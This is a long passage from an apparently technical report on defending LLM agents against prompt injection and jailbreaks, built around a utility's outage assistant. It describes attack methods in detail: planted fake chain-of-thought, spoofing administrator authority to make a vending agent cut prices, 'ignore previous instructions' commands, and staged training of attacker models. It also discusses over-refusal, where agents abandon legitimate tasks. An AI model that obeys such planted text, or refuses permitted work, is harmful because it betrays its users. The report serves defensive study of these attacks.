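StruQ and SecAlign distinguish between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The instruction hierarchy extends this to several ranks. Wallace and colleagues rank system messages first, then messages from the developer who builds the application, then the user's messages, and finally text returned by tools. Labels in the model's input show the rank of each piece of text, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

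The utility might write a developer message that forbids the outage assistant from entering a recommendation before it runs a power-flow simulation. If a reviewer asks the assistant to skip the simulation, it should decline, because the reviewer ranks below the utility in the hierarchy. A contractor's note in an outage request ranks lower still because it arrives through a tool. The assistant should use the note as information about the outage and ignore any commands in it.

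OpenAI trains models to follow higher-ranking messages over lower-ranking ones, partly using tasks that a program can grade. For instance, a high-ranking message tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and an attacker writes a lower-ranking message to extract it. Some attacks exploit unclear rules. In one case, the rule banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted that reply as a violation. A utility should therefore avoid vague rules in its instructions, since the model cannot learn from training what the utility meant.

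The model follows the instruction hierarchy only as a learned habit, so low-ranking text can still influence its output. The hierarchy also offers little protection against someone using a stolen password, because the model is meant to follow that person's requests unless they conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or it has been trained to refuse them.

### How GPT-Red trains attacker and defender together

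GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is an automated attacker that learns by competing with the models it attacks. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

GPT-Red may change only one tool response or some of the unprivileged files that the defender uses. For example, it could rewrite an email or a downloaded report, but not the user's file of standing instructions. It can usually see the user's latest message and the original text it is replacing. It can also make a limited number of test attacks on the defender, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response. A contractor filing an outage request would normally know much less.

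One round of training works as follows:

1. The software picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and chooses a model to act as the defender.
2. The software picks a place for the attack and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. It then submits one final version, and the software discards the trial runs.
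4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. GPT-Red gets no reward if it does not.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task, and works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

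GPT-Red earns its reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender has to ignore the attack and finish the original task. The second condition matters because, as He and colleagues note, an agent trained on a single score for success or failure can learn to stop work whenever a document looks suspicious. If the outage assistant did that, anyone who could file a request could stop it.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, with a different reward. A scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Training pushes GPT-Red to raise that score and the defender to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. The software rejects requests to translate forbidden material that the attack already contains, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

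### What competition adds

In smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker found a method that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker switched to a new one. Early attacks were blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included a "fake chain of thought", in which planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own.

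These experiments also give the clearest evidence that renewing the attacks helps. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a language model that did not learn, the same kind of model that could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned along with the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker were the most robust. The experiment used a smaller GPT-5 model and covered only direct injections, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, so it does not show how large the benefit is for planted documents.

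An attacker trained against a single defender often ended up with one narrow style of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine of them, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

### GPT-Red and human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of its advantage came from being able to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better with access. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still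 invent kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. It used false details to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. A utility's agent that accepts claims of authority in a message could have the same weakness, with more serious results.

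### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. It held back some material for testing, including the stronger half of one collection of attacks, a set of tasks from each main area, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. The table gives the main results for prompt injection.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
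| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks, task sets and software work kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Recorded human attacks from the competition | 0% |

The fake chain-of-thought attacks had succeeded 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not achieve these results by refusing more legitimate requests.

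The rate of up to nearly 50% comes from deliberately difficult tests, and some of the failures are grading mistakes. Still, it shows that resistance to familiar attacks carries over only partly to new attacks and new kinds of work. The perfect result against recorded human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attackers could not adapt to the new model.

For the outage assistant, attacks planted in documents matter more than those typed by a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of such indirect attacks, the average success rate per attempt was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of the model. Sol's rate was about 75 times its rate for direct attacks. An attacker who made 15 independent attempts, each with a 3.77% chance of success, would have about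 a 44% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9623¹⁵). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

The comparison with GPT-5.1 does not isolate GPT-Red's contribution, since the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red on previous models. Wallace and colleagues say this started with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement says GPT-5.3. But the tests left out the extra safeguards that surround the model in normal service, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. Wallace and colleagues still conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

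### GPT-6 and its successors

OpenAI continued to use the method for GPT-6 Astra. In its own tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, and resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

A test with Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI systems by attacking them, was less reassuring. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote software, called tools or operated a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra was tested with its safeguards enabled, so training may not explain the whole difference.

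Newer models can also be less resistant to attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that resistance to jailbreaks got worse in the GPT-6.2 models, and that it responded by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. This concerns jailbreaks, not prompt injection, but it is another reason to repeat safety tests after an upgrade.

### What the training leaves out

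Adversarial training is not designed to prevent hallucination. If the outage assistant invents a limit for line 7 when nobody is attacking it, a check for successful attacks will not detect the error. The defender's reward for completing its task may discourage wrong answers, but only where the software can recognise them. OpenAI measures factual errors separately and reports that Astra makes substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not credit GPT-Red for this improvement.

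Adversarial training also largely leaves out false documents that look ordinary. In some of GPT-Red's training tasks, the attacker replaces a document with an image, which must keep the facts and figures needed to answer the user's question. The rules therefore forbid changing a limit from 800 to 1,000 amperes, so these tasks give the model no practice with forged limits.

The attacker's goals also matter. Wallace and colleagues' examples include stealing data, running untrusted programs and deleting files. None involves getting an agent to judge a dangerous outage as routine, an attack that requires no forbidden action. The training covers web browsing, email, calendars, software work and general tool use. Some of the resistance should carry over to a utility's tools, but the published tests do not include grid operations, so they do not measure how much.

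GPT-Red also normally controls only one part of what the defender reads. A real attacker might file an outage request and send a matching vendor bulletin, so that each appears to confirm the other. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages.

Finally, the training depends on the highest-ranking instructions being genuine. If an attacker can edit the outage assistant's system prompt, the instruction hierarchy helps the attacker, because the model has learned to put that text above everything the reviewer says. The utility therefore needs to control changes to the system prompt at least as strictly as changes to its operating procedures.

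## Does adversarial training hold against an attacker who adapts?

A developer who has trained a model on known attacks can easily show that it resists them, but a real attacker can study the defence and adjust the attack after each attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the twelve, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers came from several universities and from three companies that depend on such defences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

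### Twelve defences attacked again

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and keeps and revises the best texts. The researchers ran this loop in four ways.

The first attack used the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would help. This method is unreliable for text and was used against only one defence. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that was given the description of the defence. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case. The third used a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per test case. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

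Three of the twelve defences relied on training. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a later version of SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time in its developers' static test and 96% of the time under the adaptive search. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ, usually by making its text look like a system message.

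Meta SecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two roughly shows what the training achieved. The table shows the researchers' own measurements on simulated office and travel tasks, including a static test with one standard attack text. None of these models had extra defences around it.

| Model | Static attack | Adaptive search, up to 800 attempts | Median attempts until first success |
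|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Adversarial training made the standard attack one-seventh as likely to work. Against the adaptive search, it raised the typical number of attempts needed from 14 to 37, which would barely slow an attacker with an automated program. GPT-5 Mini held out best but was still vulnerable, though an operator who had seen only the static test would have thought it immune.

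The other nine defences, which used warnings in the prompt, separate detectors or hidden test signals, did little better. The strongest detector, PIGuard, let through 71% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They tested each one in roughly the way its developers had, so the tasks, the attacker's goals and the definition of success differ. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while against Meta SecAlign it had to make an agent carry out an unwanted action. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 96% for Meta SecAlign therefore don't show which is stronger. They also gave the attackers generous resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources an attacker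 would need to break it.

People were still the most dangerous attackers. Both the search program and the human competitors attempted 29 of the scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the competitors as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the group, since up to about 500 people worked on a scenario while the program had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. In several challenges with GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions worked, but so many people tried that the group still succeeded.

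### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A static test mainly measures whether a model recognises known attacks. Developers can read the public lists of these attacks, and many use similar ones in training, so a good score may mean only that the model has learned the list.

A model that does less well on unfamiliar cases is still useful in most applications of machine learning, because most new cases resemble the ones it was trained on. But attackers choose their cases, so they will look for the ones that training missed. For example, a contractor who wants the outage assistant to overlook a conflict can file a request, see whether a reviewer queries it, and reword the next one.

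Static tests also go out of date. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests before releasing GPT-6 Astra because recent models scored too well on them for the results to mean much. An operator who kept using such a test would see near-perfect scores for every new model and couldn't tell from them which model resisted prompt injection better.

An adaptive test has the opposite weakness, because a failed search may mean that the defence is strong or that the search was poor. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this about their own methods, and say that surviving them is necessary but not sufficient to show that a defence is robust. Automated scoring can also mislead. Their attacker learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

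### Did renewed attacks change the picture?

StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers all trained on fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the developer kept searching for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search. GPT-5.6 is a good test of whether the same holds for language models, because OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red, an attacker that kept learning.

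Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tried to train an attacker that could beat GPT-5.6. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and rewarded it whenever its planted text made an agent carry out the attacker's task. It never succeeded against either version of GPT-5.6 they tested, Luna or Terra, so it received no rewards to learn from. PISmith and RL-Hammer, two methods that train attackers this way, both had a 0% success rate as a result.

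The researchers solved the problem by giving the attacker easier targets first. It trained against GPT-5 nano until it could occasionally beat Luna, then against Luna until it could occasionally beat Terra, and finally against Terra. Each step had to be small enough for the attacker to win sometimes. When they started with GPT-4o-mini, which was too easy, the attacker beat Luna within ten attempts in only 1.4% of cases.

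They tested the result on AgentDyn, a set of 560 simulated cases in which an agent shops, manages software projects or handles everyday tasks. The attacker had trained only on the software cases, and it wrote ten texts for each case without seeing how the agent responded. The table shows how often a single text worked and how often at least one of the ten did.

| Target | Did the attacker practise on it? | One attempt | Ten attempts |
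|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |

These rates are far above the roughly 3% per attempt that OpenAI found for both models in the tests reported by TechRepublic. Some gap is to be expected because the two tests used different tasks, but OpenAI also found Luna slightly safer than Terra, whereas here Luna was much less safe. A likely reason is that OpenAI tested with GPT-Red, whose attacks had shaped the models' training, while the new attacker had learned to exploit the weaknesses that remained. If so, renewed training protects well against the attacker used in training but less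 well against other attackers.

The last six rows matter most for an operator because the attacker had never practised on those models. SecOPD, a defence designed to withstand adaptive attacks, trains a model to act on input containing planted text as it would have without that text. The attacker still beat SecOPD within ten attempts in 87.1% of cases.

Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The attacker then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against Muse Spark 1.3, which it had not trained against and which Meta had announced as more resistant to prompt injection.

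Yin and colleagues did not attack GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so their results do not cover the strongest systems. The attacker did less well on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, where its success rate within ten attempts was 72.5% on Luna and 29.9% on Terra.

### More varied attacks in training

PIPETTE, the method that rewards an attacker for finding new strategies, produced the best results among trained open models. It collects its attacks from the original model and relies on their variety, rather than renewing them as the model improves. The defender learns to check, before each action, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's task.

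He and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 pairs of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, none of which appeared in training. Two search programs, TAP and a genetic search, refined the attacks over up to about 250 attempts per pair.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
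| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

An attack success rate of at most 10% after 250 attempts is much lower than any rate in the 2025 study. With only 40 pairs, however, the difference between 2.5% and 5% is a single successful attack.

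The attackers were also fairly weak. The genetic search used a model with 4 billion parameters to write its attacks and gave it no information about how PIPETTE works, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The genetic search beat SecOPD in 30% of cases after almost 250 attempts, while Yin and colleagues' trained attacker, also with 4 billion parameters, beat it in 49% with a single attempt. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attacker trained for the purpose, which He and colleagues did not test, would beat PIPETTE more often.

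### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and attack success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

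Later cards show the same contrast. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. But a VentureBeat report on another of Anthropic's 2026 cards gives a rate of 31.5% per attempt for adaptive attacks on a browser agent before safeguards, across 129 test environments. A low rate for coding is therefore weak evidence about the security of an agent that reads web pages.

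In OpenAI's newest figures, about one indirect injection in 480 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with one in 27 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used GPT-Red, the same attacker used in training, so the result may overstate the model's robustness, as GPT-5.6's did. Astra did less well in Gray Swan's external test, which is probably a better guide to what an outside attacker could achieve.

Google has published less. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies automated attacks that try to make Gemini leak data, but Google's launch material for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance without giving a number, according to VentureBeat. The 21.8% that Yin and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.6 Flash partly fills this gap. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect injection as a changing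 threat that no single fix will end.

An operator can't use these figures to rank the suppliers. One company reports the rate per attempt and another the rate after 200 attempts, only some include safeguards, and each chooses its own attacker. To compare two models, the operator would have to run the same attacks on both, on tasks like its own.

### What the protection costs

Adversarial training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. He and colleagues measured this on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. They trained two small models on attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith, using two methods. One had the model imitate correct actions, and the other rewarded it for finishing the task safely. The ranges cover the two sets of attacks.

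| Model | Tasks completed before training | After imitation | After reward-based training | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 49–54% | 55–61% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 15–16% | 26–30% | 41% |

Imitation training reduced Llama's ability to complete tasks by more than half, probably because the model learned to stop at anything that sounded like a command, and operating procedures consist largely of commands.

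PIPETTE avoided the loss, mainly by judging the model's output word by word instead of giving one score for the whole task. Larger models also kept nearly all of their ability on ordinary tasks. Under attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task less often after the training, in 87.5 to 90% of cases compared with 97.5% before. Lost performance is therefore more a risk of poor training than an unavoidable side effect, but an operator has to measure it.

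Refusing legitimate requests is a related drawback, though it comes mostly from training against misuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity-related coding tests, it also refuses malicious requests much more reliably, but turns down more legitimate ones. Filters around a model can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity work, and that organisations with a good reason can apply for the less restricted Mythos. A utility's security team that wants help testing its own control software may need to apply. Astra's results show that refusals don't have to increase.

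Whoever does the adversarial training faces a large computing bill, as with GPT-Red, and testing is expensive too. Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases with up to 800 attempts each, which could mean 64,000 agent runs to test one model. If each run of the outage assistant cost 10 cents, testing it this thoroughly could cost a utility $6,400, and the utility would need to repeat the test after every update.

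Finally, the protection may not extend to new tools. GPT-5.6's resistance carried over only partly to attacks and kinds of work kept out of its training, while PIPETTE's models kept most of their resistance on tasks and attacks they had never seen. Nobody can tell in advance which pattern a particular tool will follow. If the utility gives the outage assistant a tool for sending switching instructions to field crews, the old test results do not cover it, and the model may need more training before it can use the tool safely.

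### When the operator cannot retrain the model

Most utilities will rent a commercial model or buy a product built on one. The supplier decides which attacks the model trains on, how much performance on ordinary tasks to give up, and when to release a new version. Suppliers train for the work that most of their customers do, which is unlikely to include a small utility's outage forms.

Suppose the utility's testers find that the outage assistant accepts a forged notice from a relay manufacturer. They can report the weakness, but they can't add the example to the model's training or know whether the next version will fix it. In the meantime, they can change the instructions, add a filter or remove the tool that the attack relies on. Changing instructions and adding filters did little to stop the adaptive attackers of 2025.

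A utility that runs an open model can train it, but must then supply attacks suited to its own tools, people who can judge the results, and enough computing power to repeat the work whenever the model or the tools change. Poor training could make the assistant abandon legitimate outage requests, and any further training can weaken the refusals the original developer built in.

Anyone can buy access to the commercial model the utility uses and practise on it, so the failed attempts would not appear in the utility's logs. Yin and colleagues' results on unfamiliar models suggest that the attacker may not need to know which model that is. Limits on how many requests an outside company can file are still worth having because they restrict the final attempts, but they don't prevent an attacker from practising elsewhere first.

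### Dearer attacks, but no immunity

There is good evidence that attacks are becoming harder. In 2025, a standard attack text worked on Llama 3.3 in 35% of cases. Texts of that kind now fail completely on GPT-5.6. Two of the best automated methods also failed on it, and researchers made progress only by using a carefully planned series of targets. On OpenAI's own measure, the success rate per attempt fell by about 94% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. An attacker who copies a known text from the internet will now usually fail against a leading model.

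However, determined attackers have kept succeeding. In 2025, the human competitors won in every scenario. In 2026, a model small enough to run on a single computer beat every commercial system it was tried on in at least a fifth of cases within ten attempts. Most of the expense is in training such an attacker for the first time. It can then write new attacks cheaply and serve as the starting point for attacking the next model. Yin and colleagues have released their code. The very low rates, such as Fable 5's on coding tasks, apply to particular kinds of work and to the attackers that the developer tried.

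Which of these matters more depends on who is attacking. If the main threat is stray malicious text in web pages and bulk email, a model that resists nearly all attempts will prevent most of the trouble. The groups that have spent months mapping American control systems have the time and resources to train an attacker and wait for one success. Against them, a low success rate gives the utility more time and may produce failed attempts that its staff can notice, but it does not make it safe to give the outage assistant a power that would cause serious harm if misused once.

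## What do the three defences cover together, and what must be enforced outside the model?

A defence that fails a few times in a hundred may be good enough if another stops the attacks that get through. But retrieval, preference training and adversarial training mostly address different failures, so they back each other up less often than one might expect from three defences.

### Which failures each defence reduces

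The marks below show the usual direction of an effect, not its size. Marks for untested combinations are inferred from how the technique works.

| Failure | RAG | RLHF and other preference training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a fact | Reduces: supplies the text | Can worsen: raters may prefer a confident guess | No effect: there is no attack to train on |
| The model misreports a document | No effect: the model can still misread it | Reduces: raters can compare answer and source | No effect: there is no attack to train on |
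| The model's knowledge is out of date | Reduces: if the store holds current versions | No effect: adds few facts | No effect: adds no facts |
| A user asks for dangerous help | Can worsen: relevant documents can weaken refusals | Reduces: teaches refusal | Reduces: covers known jailbreaks |
| A user extracts private documents | Can worsen: puts more data within reach | Reduces: for open requests | Reduces: for familiar tricks |
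| A document contains a planted instruction | Can worsen: brings outside text to the model | Reduces: for plainly harmful commands | Reduces: trains the model to ignore it |
| A document contains a forged fact | Can worsen: the model follows the document | No effect: raters reward accurate quotation | No effect: the forgery looks like ordinary data |
| Poisoned training data hides a backdoor | No effect: leaves the weights alone | Can worsen: poisoned ratings can add one | No effect: the trigger is unknown |
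| The model agrees with a mistaken operator | No effect: the model can still give way | Can worsen: raters reward agreement | No effect: the operator is not an attacker |
| The model refuses legitimate work | Can worsen: alarming text can prompt a refusal | Can worsen: refusals can spread too far | Can worsen: ordinary commands can look like attacks |

The techniques help each other in some ways. Retrieval supplies the limit for line 7, so the model doesn't have to guess it, and preference training makes the model more likely to quote it accurately. Adversarial training counters some of the planted instructions that retrieval lets in.

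None of the three defences reliably reduces the last four failures. Forged facts are probably the most serious gap for the outage assistant, because retrieval makes them more dangerous and the other two defences do not address them. Backdoors are a partial exception, because preference training on clean data has removed some in experiments but not others.

The data-security survey by Chen and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) takes a simpler approach, matching each defence with one main threat: adversarial training with prompt injection, RLHF with hallucination, output filters with jailbreaks, and data cleaning with poisoning. It treats RAG mainly as a source of new risks that needs its own controls.

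Adversarial training is a reasonable match for prompt injection through planted instructions, but the survey's evidence for it is weak. Four of the five studies it lists under adversarial training used image datasets, one of them along with spam email. Those four don't show whether a language model will ignore a command in a contractor's note. The survey also warns against treating adversarial training as a universal defence and rates its relevance to RAG and agents as low.

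The survey's matching of RLHF to hallucination is only half right, because RLHF helps mainly where raters can check answers against a source. Raters could do this for at least some answers in two of the studies the survey cites, one on InstructGPT and one on a model that describes images. People trained the image model by correcting individual false statements. The survey's scheme also leaves out refusals.

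Chen and colleagues describe their comparison as an interpretation of studies that used different models, attacks and measures, not a ranking. For high-stakes uses, they recommend combining data cleaning, output filters and RLHF with controls on the document store and on tools. They add that it is still unclear how much protection each extra layer provides.

### Why three layers may protect no better than one

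Suppose an operator has three defences that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if the same attacks get past every defence, 10% still succeed, as many as with one defence alone.

Most real systems probably fall in between. For example, 2% of attacks might be able to get past every layer, while the layers act independently on the rest.

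| How the layers fail | Stopped by each layer alone | Attacks that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2% of attacks pass everything | 90% | 2.1% |
| On exactly the same attacks | 90% | 10% |

Testing each layer separately gives the same 90% in all three cases. To tell them apart, the operator has to attack the complete system.

The general formula is:

P(pass all) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × P(pass 3, given 1 and 2)

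Two layers are independent if an attack that passes the first is no more likely than any other to pass the second. That may be roughly true of attacks written without knowledge of the system. But an attacker who optimises the text keeps revising the versions that get furthest, so the attacks that survive are those that pass several layers. The adaptive attacks of 2025 defeated prompts, filters and trained models this way.

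Layers can also share a weakness without anyone looking for it. If one language model writes an answer and a similar model checks it, both may accept the same forged notice.

The three techniques in the table do not form three layers of defence against the same attack. When a contractor's note contains a planted instruction, retrieval puts that instruction into the model's prompt. Preference training and adversarial training both change the weights of the same model, and SecAlign uses a preference method for its adversarial training. If the trained model follows the instruction, nothing else blocks it unless the utility has built a control outside the model.

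A power-flow simulation is a better second layer because it does not take the note as input, so the note's wording cannot change the current it calculates for line 7. The simulation can still fail, for instance if the grid records list the wrong equipment, but an attacker would have to cause that error separately.

### How to read a test result

A supplier may report that none of 300 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick estimate of it.

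At a rate of 1% per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Trials with no success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The bound is a cautious upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower. But it applies only to attacks like those in the test, and 300 slight variations on one text provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

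Real attempts are not independent either. Resending a failed text may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the table's figures. An operator should ask the supplier how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could see the results, and whether the tasks resembled the operator's own.

Limiting attempts helps. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an outside company that can file only ten requests has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. However, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers already use AI-driven tools to break into more networks, including those of critical infrastructure organisations, and to do so faster. With similar automation, an attacker could make hundreds of attempts on an assistant through stolen or newly created accounts.

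### What security controls are worth in a RAG system

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, estimated how much money different controls save. They built a RAG system with a small DeepSeek-R1 model of 1.5 billion parameters and a document store of 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, an automated testing tool, first without protection and then with one control at a time:

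- **Access control** checks whether the user may see a document before the search. The researchers simulated a refusal by making the personal data unavailable.
- **Redaction** finds names and other personal details in the retrieved text and replaces them before the model reads it.
- **An output filter**, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checks the finished answer against a set of rules.

For each type of attack, they estimated the probability of success with Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of trials. This avoids treating an attack as impossible just because it failed every time. With 50 trials, the estimate is 2% if none succeed and 98% if all do.

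They then ran 10,000 simulations of each attack. When an attack succeeded, the simulation drew a loss from a range based on published breach costs. For a leak of personal data, the range was $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 the most likely value. The simulated average was $181,223, close to 98% of that distribution's $185,000 average.

The return on a control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the control's cost, which they set at $30,000 for all three.

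| | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data extracted | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Instructions in retrieved text followed | 160 of 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Injected instructions in the prompt followed | 500 of 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Model made to repeat a given text | 138 of 180 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Failures caused by another model's prompts | 1 of 25 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
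| Total expected loss | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return per dollar | – | $9.83 | $5.97 | $0.05 |

Access control and redaction worked because they kept the personal data from reaching the model. The output filter acted only after the model had read the data and written an answer, and in the configuration tested it stopped almost nothing.

The ranking of the controls is more believable than the dollar amounts. The researchers tested one very small model, ran each set of attacks once per control, and assumed that every control cost the same. If access control cost $300,000, it would save only about 98 cents per dollar spent. The loss figures also come from data breaches, so they don't measure what a blackout would cost.

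Access control normally decides which documents a user may see, and that should not by itself make a model ignore injected instructions. In this experiment, it made the whole collection unavailable. A reviewer at a real utility has to retrieve documents to do the job, so may not get the same protection from injections. The study also tested each control alone, so it does not show what a second or third layer adds.

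### Limiting access and tools

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish probabilistic controls, such as safety training and filters, from deterministic ones, such as permissions and fixed rules. They recommend deterministic controls wherever a requirement can be expressed outside the model. Their basic rule is that untrusted text may provide evidence or suggest a plan, but must never authorise an action.

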